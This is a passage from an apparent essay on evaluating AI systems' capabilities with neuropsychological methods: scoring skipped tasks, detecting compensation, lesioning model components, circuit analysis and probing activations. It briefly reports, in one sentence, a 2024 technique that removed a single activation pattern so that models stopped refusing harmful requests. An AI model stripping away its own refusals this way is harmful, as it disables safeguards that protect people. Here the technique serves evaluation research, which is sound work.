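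Other features of the study allow rival explanations. Most of the naming tests measured object recognition, while the tests of simple judgements mostly asked for comparisons. The models may therefore have been bad at comparing pictures, whatever the pictures showed. Some tests had only five questions, so one mistake lowered the score by 20 percentage points. Where healthy people rarely make mistakes, the standard deviation is so small that a slight shortfall can count as a clinical impairment. If people average 98% with a standard deviation of 1 point, a model that scores 95% is classed as impaired.

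A model might also fail a visual test because it doesn't understand the instructions. *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods* (2025) checked for this using the Ishihara test, in which people with normal colour vision can read a number hidden among coloured dots. The researchers asked models to report what a person with a given form of colour blindness would see. Nearly all the models could correctly describe the test and the main forms of colour blindness, but they still failed when shown the images. They therefore probably didn't fail because they were unfamiliar with the test. But this is only a single dissociation, and describing colour blindness is probably easier than working out how it affects a particular image.

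The three models in the 51-test study are now old, and newer ones may have different profiles. But *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) still describes orientation as such models' weakest capability. That study tests four models on seven eye charts, including one made up entirely of letter Es facing in different directions. Recognising the letter doesn't help on this chart, so it isolates the suspected weakness better than a test that mixes orientation with object recognition.

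### How skipping creates and hides dissociations

The models in the 51-test study were told to answer every question. When a system can skip tasks, the pattern of its scores depends partly on which tasks it skipped and how the evaluator counted them. In the section on scoring skipped tasks, the hypothetical system got 90% of the tasks it attempted right in both verbal and spatial tests. When it was made to attempt the skipped tasks too, its spatial accuracy was about 51%. Leaving those tasks out had hidden a real dissociation of more than 30 points between its verbal and spatial accuracy.

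Skipping can also create an apparent dissociation where none exists. Suppose two systems each receive 100 tasks of type A and 100 of type B. System 1 would solve 80% of either type if it tried them all, and System 2 would solve 60%. System 1 skips half the B tasks because they are tedious, though it would have solved 80% of those too. System 2 skips 35 of the 40 A tasks that it would have failed. Both attempt everything else.

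| System and task | If it attempted everything | Skips left out | Skips counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1, task A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| System 1, task B | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| System 2, task A | 60% | 92% | 60% |
| System 2, task B | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If the evaluator leaves out skipped items, System 2 scores higher on task A and System 1 scores higher on task B. If she counts them as wrong, both results reverse. The two scoring methods produce crossed double dissociations in opposite directions, although System 1 is better at both tasks and neither system has an uneven profile.

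This does not contradict the proof, which shows that more than one process affected the scores but not whether each process is an ability. Here, the additional process was the tendency to skip.

To guard against this, the evaluator can check whether the crossing holds for every possible result on the skipped tasks. System 2's true score on A could be anywhere from 60% to 95%, and System 1's is 80%, so either could be better at A. On B, System 1 could score anywhere from 40% to 90%, and System 2 scores 60%, so either could be better there too. To find out whether they cross, she would have to make both systems attempt a random sample of the tasks they skipped.

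Patients' test records have gaps too. In one sample studied by Bates and colleagues, some of the 204 patients had missed a subtest or been given a zero because they could not take it at all. The researchers excluded the zeros because a cluster of them would have distorted the correlation between tests, which left 157 patients for one pair of tests. They then repeated the analysis with the untestable patients included and got similar results. Such agreement is reassuring only if the different ways of filling the gaps cover the plausible reasons for skipping a test.

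A different error occurs when the control models skip tasks. Suppose that ten control models would solve 70% of a set of tasks on average, but they skip most of the ones they would fail and average 90% on the rest, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A new model attempts every task and solves 70%. Its modified t is about −6.4, which looks like a severe impairment, although the new model is as able as the average control. For a fair comparison, the evaluator has to make the controls attempt every task too.

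## When a system succeeds by another route

A system can have a serious weakness and show no gap in its scores, even if it attempts every task and the grading is strict. The man in the first section who reads poorly still takes the right pills, because he knows each box by its colour. A nurse who only checks which pills he takes will think he can read the labels. To find out that he can't, she would have to watch how he chooses or change something his method depends on, such as the colour of the boxes.

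Psychologists face this problem with people who seem to outgrow a developmental condition. *Conceptualising compensation in neurodevelopmental disorders* (Livingston and Happé, 2017) defines compensation as the processes that improve a person's behaviour while the underlying deficit persists. In recovery, by contrast, the deficit itself goes away.

The model case is dyslexia, which researchers usually trace to difficulty in processing the sounds of words. Some people with dyslexia read normally by adulthood. If they had recovered, they would also process sounds normally, but sensitive tests such as rapid picture naming still reveal the deficit. These readers are also slower than others under time pressure. They seem to read by other routes, such as working out a word from its context or from a familiar word with a similar spelling.

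Compensation can be shallow or deep. In shallow compensation, a person produces the right behaviour without solving the underlying problem. For example, someone who can't tell jokes from lies might learn the rule that an untrue remark is a joke if the speaker laughs. The rule fails when someone jokes with a straight face. In deep compensation, the person solves the problem by an unusual method, such as combining logic, context and tone of voice to work out what the speaker is thinking. *Quantifying compensatory strategies in adults with and without diagnosed autism* (Livingston, Shah and colleagues, 2020) compares shallow compensation to a white stick and deep compensation to echolocation. Both help a blind person get around, but echolocation also gives her a sense of the space.

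Livingston and Happé predict that shallow compensation will break down in fast or ambiguous situations, and that deep compensation will hold up but may be slow. Reports from people who compensate give these predictions partial support. *Compensatory strategies below the behavioural surface in autism* (Livingston, Shah and Happé, 2019) draws on accounts from 136 adults with social difficulties, 58 of them diagnosed as autistic. Participants described their strategies as tiring, hard to sustain under stress and often too slow for live conversation. They had answered an advert about such strategies, so their experiences may not be typical.

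### A gap between two scores

If compensation makes behaviour better than the underlying ability would predict, a researcher can look for it by measuring both. Livingston, Colvert and colleagues (2018) did this in *Good social skills despite poor theory of mind*, with a different group of 136 autistic adolescents aged 10 to 15. To measure theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel, they asked each participant to describe four animations in which one triangle tries to influence another's state of mind, and gave each description up to 2 points. They measured social behaviour in a standard session in which a trained examiner rates social difficulties.

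The researchers then divided the scores on each measure into good and poor. A theory-of-mind score of 4 or less counted as poor, because 4 was the median for similar adolescents without autism. Social behaviour counted as good if it was at least as good as the autistic group's median.

| | Good social behaviour | Poor social behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Poor theory of mind | 42 "high compensators" | 40 "low compensators" |
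| Good theory of mind | 34 "deep compensators" | 20 "unknown" |

High compensators scored 0.47 standard deviations higher than low compensators on IQ and 0.65 higher on executive function (planning, switching between rules and holding back impulses). They also reported more anxiety, by 0.53 standard deviations, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054), came from only 55 people, and did not appear in their parents' reports.

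The links with IQ and executive function make sense if these adolescents work out social rules and apply them deliberately. By analogy, an AI system with strong general reasoning may be best able to work around a specific weakness. If so, its passing a test is weaker evidence that it has the ability being tested.

Among participants with good theory of mind, the researchers found no significant differences between those with good and poor social behaviour. They concluded that IQ and executive function matter specifically when theory of mind is poor. This is convincing for executive function, where the difference shrank from 0.65 to 0.07, but less so for IQ, where the difference shrank only from 0.47 to 0.31 in a smaller sample. A significant and a non-significant result may hardly differ, as with the scores of 68 and 69 in the last section.

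The high compensators also had slightly better theory of mind than the low compensators, by 0.4 standard deviations (p = 0.09), so some of their apparent compensation could be a milder deficit. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely. The "deep compensators" passed both measures, so they may simply have had good theory of mind.

Median splits also treat scores of 4 and 5 as different in kind, although they differ by only one extra point for one description. And they produce apparent compensators by chance. Suppose 200 people, none of whom compensates, take two tests that measure the same ability imperfectly and correlate at 0.7. About 25 of them will still score in the bottom half on the first test and the top half on the second.

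Chance probably doesn't fully explain the result, because parents also reported fewer social difficulties in high compensators than in low ones. But theory of mind and social behaviour were only loosely related. Social behaviour was good in 51% of participants with poor theory of mind and 63% of those with good theory of mind. This could mean that many participants compensated, or that the two tests had little to do with each other.

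*Camouflaging and autism* (Arnold, Bitsika and Sharpley, 2026) reviews 389 studies of how autistic people hide or make up for their difficulties. It criticises the use of gaps between two measures, because a gap may be measurement error or reflect the ordinary effort to make a good impression, and because the gaps correlate only weakly with people's own reports of camouflaging. The review adds that non-autistic children also learn social skills through some of the strategies that researchers call compensation, such as rehearsing conversations. A person who uses these strategies may therefore be acquiring the skill rather than bypassing it.

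An evaluator of AI systems can deal with measurement error more easily than a psychologist can, by testing the system again on new questions. If she picked out the system because of a lucky score, the gap between the two scores should shrink. If the gap remains, she knows it is real, but she still has to find out what causes it.

### Passing a face test from the hairline

The Benton test, a standard clinical test of face perception, was in use for decades before researchers noticed that people could pass it by a substitute route. The test, which dates from 1968, shows a target face above six others, and the person taking it picks out the ones that show the same person. *An Update of the Benton Facial Recognition Test* (Murray, Bennetts and colleagues, 2021) describes two studies that revealed the problem. In 2003, Duchaine and Weidenfeld hid the inner features of the faces, and most healthy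 people still got normal scores using the hairline and eyebrows. A year later, Duchaine and Nakayama found that 7 of 11 people with developmental prosopagnosia, a lifelong difficulty in recognising faces, scored normally on the full test, so a normal score was poor evidence of normal face perception.

Some test designers cropped out the hair, which removes the cue but makes the task less like recognising people in daily life. Murray and colleagues used photographs taken on different days, often with different cameras, so that hair, skin and lighting varied and no longer identified the person reliably. Others had recommended timing the test, because a patient may reach a normal score by a laborious method. *The man who mistook his neuropsychologist for a popstar* describes a patient, DY, who scored just within the normal range but took 12 minutes because he compared the faces feature by feature.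 Healthy adults in Murray and colleagues' older group averaged about four minutes on a computerised version.

Murray and colleagues gave both versions to 32 people with developmental prosopagnosia. Scored on accuracy and time together, the original test identified nine as impaired and the new one 15. Across both versions, 17 people showed some impairment. Nine of them were impaired only in speed, five only in accuracy, and three in both, so a tester who ignored time would have missed more than half.

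The other 15 passed everything. They may have compensated too well for either test to detect, or they may perceive faces normally but have trouble remembering them. Slowness is also ambiguous, because healthy people aged 40 to 60 took 348 seconds on the new test while younger adults took 254 with the same accuracy. A tester therefore has to compare each person with others of a similar age.

### Capability contortions

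*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to AI. It defines artificial general intelligence as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, taken from a leading theory of human intelligence, and assigns 10 points to each.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
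| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, but users can easily overlook this because its strengths cover for the weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". A model that cannot retain what it learned yesterday can reread an entire project today if its context window, the text it can take in at once, is large enough. They argue that this takes a lot of computation and will not scale to work that builds up over weeks. Similarly, a model that misremembers facts can look them up. Search then hides both the model's unreliable recall of what it learned in training and its lack of a memory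 of its own experiences that it can update.

These scores are a year old, and newer systems have more support. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects GPT-5.4 to do better in an agentic harness, especially on memory. But a harness usually saves notes for the model to reread, which Hendrycks and colleagues might count as another contortion. A higher memory score would then show that the whole system remembers better, but not necessarily the model itself.

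The paper tries to avoid the problem by using tests that isolate single abilities instead of broad tasks. But those tests isolate abilities in people because people tend to solve them in similar ways. A model may pass one by a route no person would use, so even a narrow test needs checking for compensation. The research on people suggests four checks: removing the suspected support, choosing tasks on which the substitute fails, measuring the time or tokens used, and changing the form of the task.

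### Removing the suspected support

The simplest check is to take away whatever the system may be relying on. As earlier sections described, Qwen3-4B got fewer maths questions right when it could not pass any to a larger model, and OpenAI's Astra scored much lower on ARC-AGI-3 without a powerful harness.

A drop in score after a support is removed does not always measure how much the support contributed. A model that has learned to work with a search tool may waste effort trying to call it when it is gone. The evaluator can check for this by removing the tool on tasks that don't need it. If scores fall there too, some of the original drop is due to disruption.

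When the suspected support is a clue in the question itself, the evaluator may be unable to remove it. The evaluator can instead remove the material that the intended ability needs, as Duchaine and Weidenfeld did. For a model that handles images, this means asking about a picture without showing it.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a test in which five models answered 4,751 questions without seeing the accompanying images. At least one model was correct on 2,190 questions, or 46%. Guessing, rather than clues in the text, could account for most of these. If five models guess independently on a yes-or-no question, at least one will be right 97% of the time, and the actual figure was 86%. For multiple-choice questions, guessing would give 70%, and the actual figure was 61%. The remaining questions were open-ended, and at least one model correctly answered 17.5% of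 them, or about 340. Guessing among listed options cannot explain these, although a common default answer might sometimes be right.

A score that stays the same without the image can also mislead. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested three models on a set of spatial tasks with the images removed. Scores fell by up to 60 percentage points on some tasks and barely changed on three. But on one of those three, all the models scored zero even with the images, so the unchanged score wasn't evidence of another route. The clearest evidence of one came from a five-option question about volume with a fixed layout. Gemma4-31B scored 100% on it without the image, compared with 20% for random guessing.

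Partial removal is harder to interpret. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a given object appeared in a picture. It deleted 75% of the image tokens, the units in which a model receives a picture, and accuracy fell by only about 3%. This resembles the Benton result, but Duchaine and Weidenfeld covered the features before anyone saw the faces, whereas *Seeing without Looking* deleted tokens after the model's image encoder had processed the whole picture. The remaining tokens could therefore still carry information about the deleted areas. A quarter of a picture, scattered across it, may also be enough to recognize an object such as a dog.

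### Tasks on which the substitute fails

The evaluator can also leave the system's supports in place and choose tasks where they don't help. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) tried this by rewriting questions about the same images to remove clues from the wording. All eleven models did worse on the new questions, and worst on those written directly from the image. The paper notes that the new questions might simply be harder.

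To settle this, the researchers withheld the images from six of the models. Accuracy on the rewritten questions fell to between 1% and 9%, so the models needed the images. They also needed them for the original questions, which they answered correctly 40–69% of the time with the image and 5–9% without it. They could not have been answering many of the original questions from the wording alone, so losing that route can't explain much of the drop on the rewritten ones. More of the drop may come from the rewritten questions being harder, or from the loss of a mixed route, in which a model recognises a kitchen and guesses that it contains a kettle.

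A better task makes the substitute route produce a particular wrong answer. To test whether a model counts what is in a picture, an evaluator could show it a chair with five legs and ask how many legs it has. If the model relies on the fact that chairs usually have four legs, it will answer "four". If the picture is merely hard to make out, its mistakes should also include some threes and sixes. Unlike a lower score, the pattern of errors can therefore distinguish a substitute route from a hard question.

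### Extra time and tokens

A third check is to measure how long the system takes, because a roundabout method often takes longer, as in DY's case, where it took 12 minutes. For a language model, the natural measure is the number of tokens it writes before answering. Suppose two models each find the shortest route on 95% of both small and large maps. The first writes about 200 tokens for any map. The second lists every junction, and writes 300 tokens for a small map and 6,000 for a large one. With no limit on length, they score the same. If the evaluator caps both at 1,000 tokens, the second will probably fail most of the large maps.

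The second model may be wordy, or may check its work more often. The evaluator can compare its token use on maps with its token use on other, similarly demanding tasks. If it also writes twenty times as much for hard arithmetic as for easy arithmetic, the extra length on maps is not evidence of a spatial weakness.

In Ackerman's 2026 experiment, described in the section on task choice, several recent models could tell when they lacked information, but only if they reasoned in writing first. They may have been compensating for a weakness by working out step by step what people grasp at once. Reasoning in writing may also be their normal way of working, since language models do many multi-step tasks better when they can write out the steps.

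Token counts are also an incomplete measure of effort because they leave out the processing a model does before it writes each word. A substitute route that leaves no written trace will therefore look as quick as the intended one.

### Unfamiliar forms of the same problem

Shallow compensation tends to depend on the form of a task, so the fourth check is to change the form and keep the underlying problem. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five leading models 80 programming problems in five esoteric languages, which hobbyists design to be strange and which rarely appear in training data. The models scored between 0% and 11% in these languages, although the best of them solved all 80 problems in Python or JavaScript.

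The models may have been matching familiar Python patterns instead of reasoning about the problems. But the switch to unfamiliar languages also made the problems harder. One of the languages, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, so a short line of Python can become a long and error-prone string of symbols. A model that understood the problem could still fail to write the program. A fairer test might use a language identical to Python except for its keywords, which would be unfamiliar but no more demanding.

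Agents may also find a way round the unfamiliar form. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) describes agents that use metaprogramming, writing programs that produce or process other programs. For example, an agent could write a Python program that prints the Brainfuck program it needs. That would be a general and useful skill, but success would then be poor evidence that the agent can reason in Brainfuck. To measure that, the evaluator has to combine two checks and take away the tools for running Python.

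### Whether compensated success counts

Anyone who only wants to know whether a system will do a job has good reason to count success that works around a weakness. Capability depends on stated conditions, and if those conditions include a search tool, a system that finds the right answer by searching has the capability. The tool will be available on the job as well as in the test. People also rely on notes, calculators and colleagues, and we still consider them competent.

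Calling a route a substitute can also be unfair. Arnold and colleagues mention the objection that the term "compensation" implies that the usual human way is the standard and everything else is a workaround. The objection is stronger for AI, which has no usual human development to depart from. A model that multiplies by a method no schoolchild uses has no weakness in multiplication if the method works on every number, takes little computation and needs no outside help. Deep compensation that passes all four checks may differ from the intended ability only in how it works.

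The argument against counting success by another route is that the route may stop working when conditions change. A man who recognises his pills by the colour of the box is safe only until the manufacturer redesigns it. While a support works, strengths make up for weaknesses, roughly as in the additive model, but without it the weakest ability may determine the result. A score from before the change will then be too high, and the evaluator could not have known this from the score.

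The harm from counting compensated successes depends on how often the support will be missing. Suppose a system completes 90% of jobs with search and 30% without it. If search is unavailable for 5% of jobs, the system will complete 87% overall, so counting those successes does little harm. If search is unavailable for 40% of jobs because they concern private records, the overall rate falls to 66%. An evaluator who reports both the 90% and the 30% lets users calculate the rate for their own mix of jobs.

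An average can still understate the risk, because a support such as search often fails for every job at once. Someone can redo the failures by hand if the 5% of jobs without search are scattered through the year, but if an outage causes them all to fall within two weeks, the system will fail at most of its work during that time.

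## What damaging or reading a model's internals adds

Even after removing a support, an evaluator still has to judge the system by what it does. If a model declines to add two numbers, the evaluator has no answer to mark. But the model has still processed the question, and the values it computed along the way, called activations, may show whether it had worked out the answer or was likely to get it wrong. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that activations contain information beyond the model's predictions of the next word.

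An evaluator with access to a model's internals can damage one part and see which tasks the model then fails. She can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to read information from the model's activations. With a probe, she can learn something about a task that the model never attempts. Damaging the model only produces results if it still attempts the tests, so this method is more useful for finding out whether two abilities depend on the same parts.

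An intervention sometimes removes the avoidance itself. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues stopped models from refusing harmful requests by removing a single activation pattern from every layer. An evaluator could then grade the model on tasks it used to refuse, although the intervention might also affect how well it does them.

### Damaging one part at a time

Most language models are a stack of layers, and each layer has two main components. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network processes the information at each position. To see what a component contributes, a researcher can lesion it, which means setting some or all of its weights (the numbers it learned in training) to zero. She gives the model the same tasks before and after the lesion and looks for new mistakes.

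In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five models with about a billion parameters each. Each lesion zeroed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the weights in one of seven parts of a layer, four in attention and three in the feed-forward network. The damaged models then answered 20 prompts from a text version of a clinical test for aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash checked 112,426 answers for 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning, false starts and wandering off topic. When asked to describe a boy pushing a girl, one model kept repeating the same sentence after attention damage and only the word "the" after feed-forward damage.

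Both kinds of damage caused symptoms about equally often, in 59.4% of answers after feed-forward damage and 56.8% after attention damage. The mix of symptoms differed reliably but only slightly, with the two average profiles 3.7 percentage points apart across all 21 symptoms combined. Compared with attention damage, feed-forward damage made unclear meaning 2.7 points more common and false starts 1.0 point more common. The other six of the eight largest differences could be due to chance. The result for false starts fits badly with the paper's summary, in which attention damage harms fluency more.

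Problems with grammar and meaning were most common after lesions in early layers, while lesions in roughly the last 30% of layers had almost no effect. The model may still use its late layers, however. In a model with 7 billion parameters, Roll and colleagues detected symptoms only when they damaged several layers at once. A larger model may use a part for a task and still be able to do the task without it.

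### Specific deficits and general damage

Damage that makes a model worse at everything can look like a specific deficit if the evaluator tests only one ability. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026) zeroed the top 1% of the weights that were important across several languages. In one model, this raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. That model would fail almost any test, so its failure on a grammar test would not be evidence that the zeroed weights are specialised for grammar.

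The usual control for a lesion is random damage to the same number of weights. But random damage is often much milder, because a model can lose many of its parts with little effect. A fairer control increases the random damage until it lowers the average score as much as the lesion does. Suppose a model scores 90% on both arithmetic and reading, and a lesion lowers arithmetic to 50% and reading to 84%. If the matched random damage lowers them to 51% and 83%, arithmetic fell further because it is more fragile, not because the lesion was specific to it.

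Roll and colleagues checked whether the severity of the damage could explain their result. The attention and feed-forward profiles were still a little over 3.2 points apart after they adjusted for the total number of symptoms, and when they compared lesions that left answers of similar length. In two models, they matched lesions by how much they changed the model's next-word predictions and its final internal state, and the profiles still differed. They acknowledge that none of these checks matches the two kinds of damage perfectly.

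Zeroing weights can also do harm beyond removing what those weights contributed, because the rest of the model then receives values unlike any in its training. In a smaller check, Roll and colleagues replaced weights with their average value instead of zero and got similar results.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) shows another way that a search for specific deficits can mislead. The researchers disabled attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each attention component, to find sets whose loss made a model talk like people with aphasia when it retold Cinderella or explained how to make a sandwich. Speech is halting and ungrammatical in Broca's aphasia, and fluent but makes little sense in Wernicke's. A classifier trained on patients' speech judged the resemblance. It had a separate category for "model scrambles", such as endless loops and stray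 brackets, so that a model that had merely broken down would not count as aphasic.

The search succeeded in 54 of 66 cases. But when models with Broca's or Wernicke's lesions answered other prompts, the intended type of aphasia appeared in only 1 of 184 answers. The lesions did cause general damage, lowering the median score on 15 short questions about comprehension and repetition from 8.5 to 4. The researchers had searched for lesions that changed one answer in a particular way, so it is not surprising that the intended aphasia rarely appeared in other answers. An evaluator who finds a lesion by searching needs to test it on new tasks, just as she would recheck a striking gap picked from a large table of scores.

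### Whether two abilities share parts

In the same study, lesions for different deficits had many heads in common. For a given model and task, the Broca's and Wernicke's lesions shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, and across all the pairs there were three times as many shared heads as expected by chance. Damage to many of the same heads can therefore produce deficits that look like opposites. Some of the shared heads may matter to language in general, so that losing them contributes to either deficit.

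A lesion shows how the rest of a model performs without a part, but not what that part does in the intact model. Unplugging a lamp turns off the light, for example, even though the plug doesn't produce light. Damage can also impair one ability more than another when neither has its own module, as happened in Plaut's network.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, tested whether parts of a model are sufficient for a task as well as necessary. They looked for circuits, which are small sets of connections that can do a task almost as well as the whole model. To test a circuit for grammatical agreement, a researcher gives the model "The keys on the cabinet", which should lead to "are", and replaces the activations outside the circuit with those from "The key on the cabinet", which should lead to "is". If the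 model still favours "are", the circuit contains most of what the task needs.

The researchers found circuits in five models for formal tasks, such as agreement and forming plurals, and for functional tasks, such as recalling capital cities and tracking which box holds an object. They first measured overlap, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number of distinct connections across both. The median was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task, so the circuits for formal tasks overlapped only slightly more with one another than with those for functional tasks.

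They then tested each circuit on the other tasks and measured how much of the full model's performance it recovered. The median was 0.11 from one formal task to another and 0.14 from one functional task to another. Between the two groups, it was only 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which group the circuit came from. By this measure, the formal tasks did form a distinct group.

Overlap and cross-task performance can disagree because some connections matter more than others. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. If those 20 account for most of each circuit's performance, each circuit may be able to do much of the other's task. If they only do routine processing that every task needs, neither circuit will do well on the other's task. Cross-task performance is therefore a better guide to whether a weakness in one ability is likely to affect another. A circuit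 for one formal task typically recovered only about a tenth of the performance on another, so the formal tasks form only a loose group.

Circuit analysis has another drawback for studying weaknesses, because it requires a task that the model already does well. If the model fails at the task, there is no successful behaviour for a circuit to reproduce.

### Comparing damaged models with patients

If damaged models failed in the same ways as patients with brain damage, evaluators could borrow much of what clinicians know. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reported that lesions aimed at Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia caused more aphasia-like decline than random lesions of the same size. Roll and colleagues also found some resemblance, but the differences were much larger. Meaning was unclear in 45%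 of 6,000 human speech samples, most of them from people with aphasia, and in 14% of the damaged models' answers. Repetitive loops appeared in 11% of the human samples and 43% of the models' answers.

In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) made a more precise comparison by predicting which errors would match. They added random noise to the weights of LLaVA 1.6, a 13-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, and collected about 37 million attempts at naming pictures. They compared these with the responses of 88 people with aphasia after a stroke, who had named the same 175 pictures. For each type of response, they checked whether the pictures that most often led patients to give it also most often led the model to do so.

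Calling a cat a "dog" is choosing a word with a related meaning, and calling it a "mat" is choosing one with a similar sound. LLaVA chooses between words but never assembles them from speech sounds, so the researchers predicted that errors in choosing a word would match and that two kinds of sound-based error would not.

| Response | Prediction | Correlation across pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct name | Match | 0.50 |
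| Unrelated word | Match | 0.44 |
| No response | None made | 0.42 |
| Word similar in both meaning and sound | Match | 0.41 |
| Nonword that sounds like the right word | None made | 0.35 |
| Word with a related meaning | Match | 0.32 |
| Word with a similar sound | No match | 0.11 |
| Nonword unlike the right word | No match | 0.08 |

All six predictions held, and only the last two correlations could easily be due to chance. But the boundary is less sharp than these results suggest. The 95% confidence interval for similar-sounding words (−0.04 to 0.26) overlaps with the one for related meanings (0.17 to 0.46). Nonwords that sound like the right word also matched, though producing them would seem to involve speech sounds. Some matches may occur only because certain pictures, such as the stethoscope, are hard for anyone to name.

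The study suggests that if evaluators know a system lacks some process, they can predict which human error patterns it will not share. Inferring a system's processes from its errors is riskier, because two systems can fail on the same pictures for different reasons.

### Reading information with a probe

To build a probe for grammar, a researcher labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, runs the model on them and records its activations at one layer. She trains a simple classifier to predict the labels from the activations, then tests it on new sentences. If the classifier does well on these, the activations contain information about grammar, even if the model can't answer questions about it.

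*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison of probing with prompting, tested models on pairs of sentences such as "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter". When asked which sentence was better, the models averaged 56.1% on syntax, barely above chance, while probes of their internals reached 97%. The researchers concluded that the models were more competent than their answers suggested.

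The comparison favours the probes, which learned from labelled examples while the models got only a question. He and colleagues also trained probes on random numbers instead of activations, and marked down any result that such a probe could partly reproduce. This guards against some shortcuts. But activations carry information about the words, which random numbers do not, so a probe trained on activations may have learned the grammatical rule for itself. As *Before the Choice* (2026) points out, a deterministic model's activations contain only information that was already in its input. A classifier trained on the text alone is therefore a stronger control.

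### Information that the model does not use

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the information may be left over from earlier processing and have no effect on the answer. To find out whether the model uses it, a researcher has to change it and see whether the answer changes.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested six models, each at eight points in its training. A probe could read the relevant information almost perfectly from the earliest point onwards. But pushing the activations in the direction the probe identified made no detectable difference to the answers in 43 of the 48 cases. Xun tried only one simple kind of push, so a different intervention might have had an effect.

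A model can also fail because it doesn't use information it holds. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a text that paired one label with "apple" and, after a long stretch of filler, another label with "banana". After more filler, the models had to say which word went with the first label. When Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong word, a probe could still recover the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. With 1,024 tokens of filler, the model got none of 400 questions right. Restating the correct pairing closer to the question raised that to 399.

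In a capability profile, the original result is still a failure, because the model attempted the task and gave the wrong word. But the probe helps explain the failure. The model had taken in the right word and did not use it when the pairing was far away, so a reminder may help more than teaching it new facts.

### Predicting success before the model answers

Some probes predict whether the model will get a question right before it has written anything. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built one for each of six open models:

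1. They gave the model trivia questions and recorded its activations at the end of each question.
2. They let it answer and marked the answers.
3. They averaged the activations for questions it got right, did the same for those it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction.
4. They scored new questions by how far their activations lay along that direction.

They compared the probe with the model's stated confidence and with a classifier that used only the question's text. The table shows the results for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B. Scores are on the same scale as the ADeLe predictions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

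| Questions | Probe | Text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Famous people's birth years | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| School maths word problems | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The probe was trained only on trivia. It was useless on maths word problems, but it outperformed the text-only classifier on other factual questions, so it must have picked up something about the model and not just about the questions.

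That failure may come from training on trivia. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on maths problems, and one small model's probe scored 0.84 on maths. They also found that activations reflected how hard people find a problem more clearly than how often the model would solve it. But probes trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than human difficulty ratings did. An evaluator who rates demand levels by what people find hard may therefore miss some of a model's particular weaknesses.

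Long reasoning makes prediction harder. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from low to high, its accuracy on maths rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's score fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more complex probe scored 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information was still present but harder to extract. The model's success may also depend on reasoning it has not yet done when the probe reads its internals.

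Such a probe could help estimate how a system would do on tasks it skipped. The invented system in the section on scoring attempted 80 of 200 spatial tasks and got 72 right. An evaluator could train a probe on those 80 and apply it to the other 120. The probe would probably be poor, because it would have only 8 failures to learn from. The evaluator would also have to assume that the signs of failure are the same in skipped tasks as in attempted ones. Forcing the system to attempt a random sample of the skipped tasks would test that assumption and give the probe more failures.

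She would also have to make sure that the probe predicts failure, not avoidance. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that questions the model answered with "I don't know" had especially low probe scores, which they take as a sign that the probe measures confidence. But they counted those answers as wrong when training the probe, so it may partly have learned to recognise when the model would decline. For a study of avoidance, it would be safer to leave such answers out of the training data.

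### Models that outsiders cannot open

Outside evaluators cannot use these methods on models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights. Most of the lesion experiments used models with about 14 billion parameters or fewer, and Hanna and colleagues could not search for circuits in models much larger than 8 billion because the search required too much memory and computing power. Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones, as the lesions that had no effect at 7 billion parameters show. A probe built for one model generally will not work on another, because each model arranges its activations differently.

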